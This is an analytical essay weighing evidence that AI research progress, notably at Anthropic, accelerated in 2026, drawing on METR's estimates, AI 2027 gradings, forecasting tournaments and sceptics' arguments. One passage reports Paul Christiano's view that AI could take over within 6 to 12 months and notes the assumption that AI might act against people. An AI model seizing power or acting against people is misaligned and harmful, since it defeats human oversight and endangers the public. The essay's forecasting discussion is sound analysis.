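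That procedure treats METR's estimate as if it were close to certain, but METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. Adding the requirement that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2 times in May makes the date later. The simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The mid-2028 date comes from extrapolating staff's own reports of their productivity, which may be too optimistic. The February date is the least secure of these results. A date sometime in 2027 has wider support, though much of it comes from data about one company.

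### Is reality ahead of AI 2027 or behind it?

AI Futures also grades its scenario by comparing how far each measure has moved with how far it was predicted to move. In August, it judged that progress was at about 70–90% of the predicted speed. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted speed, and in early 2028 at 60%.

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), gave a similar answer. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and described progress as only about a month behind. But the scenario was then less than six months old. Covering five months of predicted progress in six is about 83% of the predicted pace, and at that rate the last predictions in a two-year forecast would come true almost five months late.

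The average combined very different results. Second Thoughts pointed out that in an earlier grading, which gave 65% overall, AI's speedup of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. Revenue was then at 80% of the prediction and later exceeded it.

The August update also lists qualitative predictions that were wrong. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened, and leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security. But the predicted gap of about six months between the best American and Chinese models seemed roughly right.

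In August, the group judged that reality was moving more slowly than the scenario. In November, it concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Most of this reversal came from a change in measurement, not from events in those three months. The group's own estimate, made from outside, had put the speedup of research among the measures furthest behind, while METR's estimate from inside Anthropic put it ahead. The new estimate may well be better, since METR had far better data, but the jump from behind to ahead is weak evidence of how fast the speedup was growing.

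### Panels and platforms with a track record

Forecasts of AI test results can be checked within a year or two, while forecasts of superintelligence can't be checked yet. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind. Its forecasters expected the best AI to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, in June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%.

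Steinhardt repeated the comparison a year later, in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023). The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best and was well calibrated. AI experts in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute came second. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other subjects, came third and probably underestimated progress. Hypermind's forecasters came last. The ranking rests on only two benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about which group to trust.

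The institute reviewed its tournament in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but the experts had given it 3.7 times the probability, so a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should have started to trust the experts more.

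These misses went in one direction, but they don't show that progress accelerated. People can underestimate a steady trend if they start from the wrong baseline or expect it to flatten. Forecasters should record the rate of progress they expect as well as a final score, so that they can later tell a wrong baseline from a real change in pace.

### The case for a steady trend

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in May 2026, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that people were misreading METR's chart. He objected that the chart covers only software tasks and requires success on only half of them. He added that much of the recent gains probably came from tools attached to the models, and that Claude Mythos Preview was close to trend on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index.

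A year earlier, Marcus had gone further in *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, calling the chart's vertical axis arbitrary. The essay argued that the same model could score 50% on question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds or on ones that take 20 minutes, depending on which questions someone chose.

Most of this concerns the level of ability, not how fast it grows. The point about the broader index is stronger, but it relies on a chart by the technologist Ramez Naam that, according to a comment on Todd's essay, only converts scores from Anthropic's own index. In the same data, Mythos is near the industry's trend and well above Anthropic's. Marcus was right that the industry's frontier had not clearly left its trend, but one company could still have sped up.

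Naam made the most detailed case in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too. His argument is about whether progress will keep speeding up on its own, so a pace that has doubled and then stays constant would not contradict it.

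After METR's report, Naam accepted that Anthropic had accelerated but thought much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. That is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since spending also pays for experiments and staff. Naam also calculates that time horizons converted from index scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* repeats Naam's argument about such charts but relies on Naam's chart, so it adds no separate evidence.

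The best new evidence for a steady trend comes from OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI published richer data than METR could and found only a small rise in its own models' rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. Yet many of its staff were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. If AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace, it would probably have had a larger effect at OpenAI too. Anthropic may have used AI better or started further behind, but OpenAI's result makes an industry-wide doubling less likely.

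### The case for waiting

Benjamin Todd's essay on the first months of 2026 concluded that it was too early to tell whether AI progress had left its long-run trend. Todd doubted that productivity gains from Mythos could explain six months of progress in two. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put it at about 1.6 times. Because research also needs computing power, Todd estimated that a gain of 1.6 times would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times.

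He also named five things to watch over the next three months: the 80% time horizon of Mythos, the index scores of the next one or two big models, Anthropic's revenue, better estimates of AI's effect on productivity, and the price of computing power, which had risen 30% in four months after years of falling. Kahn and Rich recommend checking several measures like this, since a real acceleration should show up in more than one at once.

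The early results were mixed. Todd expected Mythos to have an 80% horizon of about 6 hours if the acceleration was real. METR's chart shows about 4 hours, still far above the previous model's. The next big releases, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5, were close to trend, one on Anthropic's index and the other on the public one. Those results made waiting reasonable in the summer. By November, METR had supplied the better estimate of productivity, and Todd had changed his position. Zvi reports that Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

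Waiting for confirmation has a downside that this evidence cannot measure. If the pace doubles and it takes a year to confirm, as much will have changed by then as would have changed in two years at the old pace. Someone who thinks the question is still open can therefore consistently support precautions now.

### The case that acceleration is under way

Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR tried different statistical methods and benchmarks and left out certain models, and nearly every version still showed progress at about twice the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that allowing for a one-off jump at Mythos lowers the rate to about 1.4 times the old one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were the only evidence Anthropic left unredacted, and that METR based its conclusion mainly on the rest, which outsiders cannot check.

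Other evidence also suggests a speedup. The share of Anthropic's research work that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check whether the speedup was only Anthropic catching up. He had expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced, so his agreement is stronger evidence than that of someone who already believed it.

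People who had doubted a large acceleration have also changed their minds. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the report makes superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Anthropic has also changed its position since August. According to Rodriguez, the company says in its latest share-sale filing that it has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The filing is partly a forecast, since it draws on what Anthropic expects from its next models.

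Some forecasts go well beyond the evidence on pace. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very many people or a government will be overthrown. Zvi reports that he also thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until safety improves. Such a forecast also depends on assumptions about how quickly AI would turn research ability into power and whether it would act against people. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, but Mother Jones notes that she also wants far more concrete evidence made public.

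### Should people have changed their minds sooner?

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the report surprised people who should have been ready for it. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months, and Anthropic had reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. He says he made only minor updates because he had already made the major ones. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and worries that others now treat superintelligence that year as the normal expectation.

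Bayes' rule supports part of his criticism. A forecaster who expects the next report to show a speedup should raise the forecast before the report arrives, then adjust only for what they didn't expect. For someone who had accepted 1.5 and then Anthropic's next figure of 1.7, METR's 1.9 was a small increase.

But before November those figures came from a company that benefits when people think its products are improving quickly, and they depended heavily on one high-scoring model. METR's staff were outsiders who also had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their report was new evidence about whether the earlier figures were right. People who had ignored those figures entirely were too slow to update, and people who had discounted them heavily had reason to make a larger update in November.

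The same observation can also reasonably move two people's forecasts in opposite directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his odds of early automation because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible. Someone who had expected a plateau could have raised theirs in response to the same year. A change of direction a year later shows that the first update turned out to be misleading, but not that it was unreasonable.

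### Forecasts that could be proved wrong

The most useful forecasts in this record specified a result before it was known. In April 2025, AI Futures argued that time horizons were growing faster than METR's seven-month doubling. A few days later, METR's results for OpenAI's newest models fit the faster curve, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* reports. This is only one success, based on a few related models, and METR had already suggested that growth might have sped up. But the two curves gave different values for the next point, so the result could have counted against the forecast.

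When forecasters publish probabilities in advance, readers can judge how surprising an outcome was. AI Futures had stated its baseline in August, so readers could tell in November that the new estimate lay in the top 4% of its most aggressive forecast. Without that record, the group could have believed afterwards that it had expected something similar. A vague warning that progress might speed up would have seemed equally accurate whatever METR found.

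It also helps to break a distant forecast into nearer ones. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI", roughly AI that outperforms leading experts in most fields, by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt credits the company for making a prediction but regrets that it named no intermediate steps. He worked out what progress the forecast would require along the way, so that readers could judge it before its final date.

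Greenblatt used his own earlier predictions in the same way. He had expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that they were about 20 times as long, and possibly well over 100. He thought horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's, and he saw no sign that this gap was growing quickly. Because he had made a numerical prediction for one kind of task, he could see which part of his forecast had failed and raise his estimate of the pace of progress.
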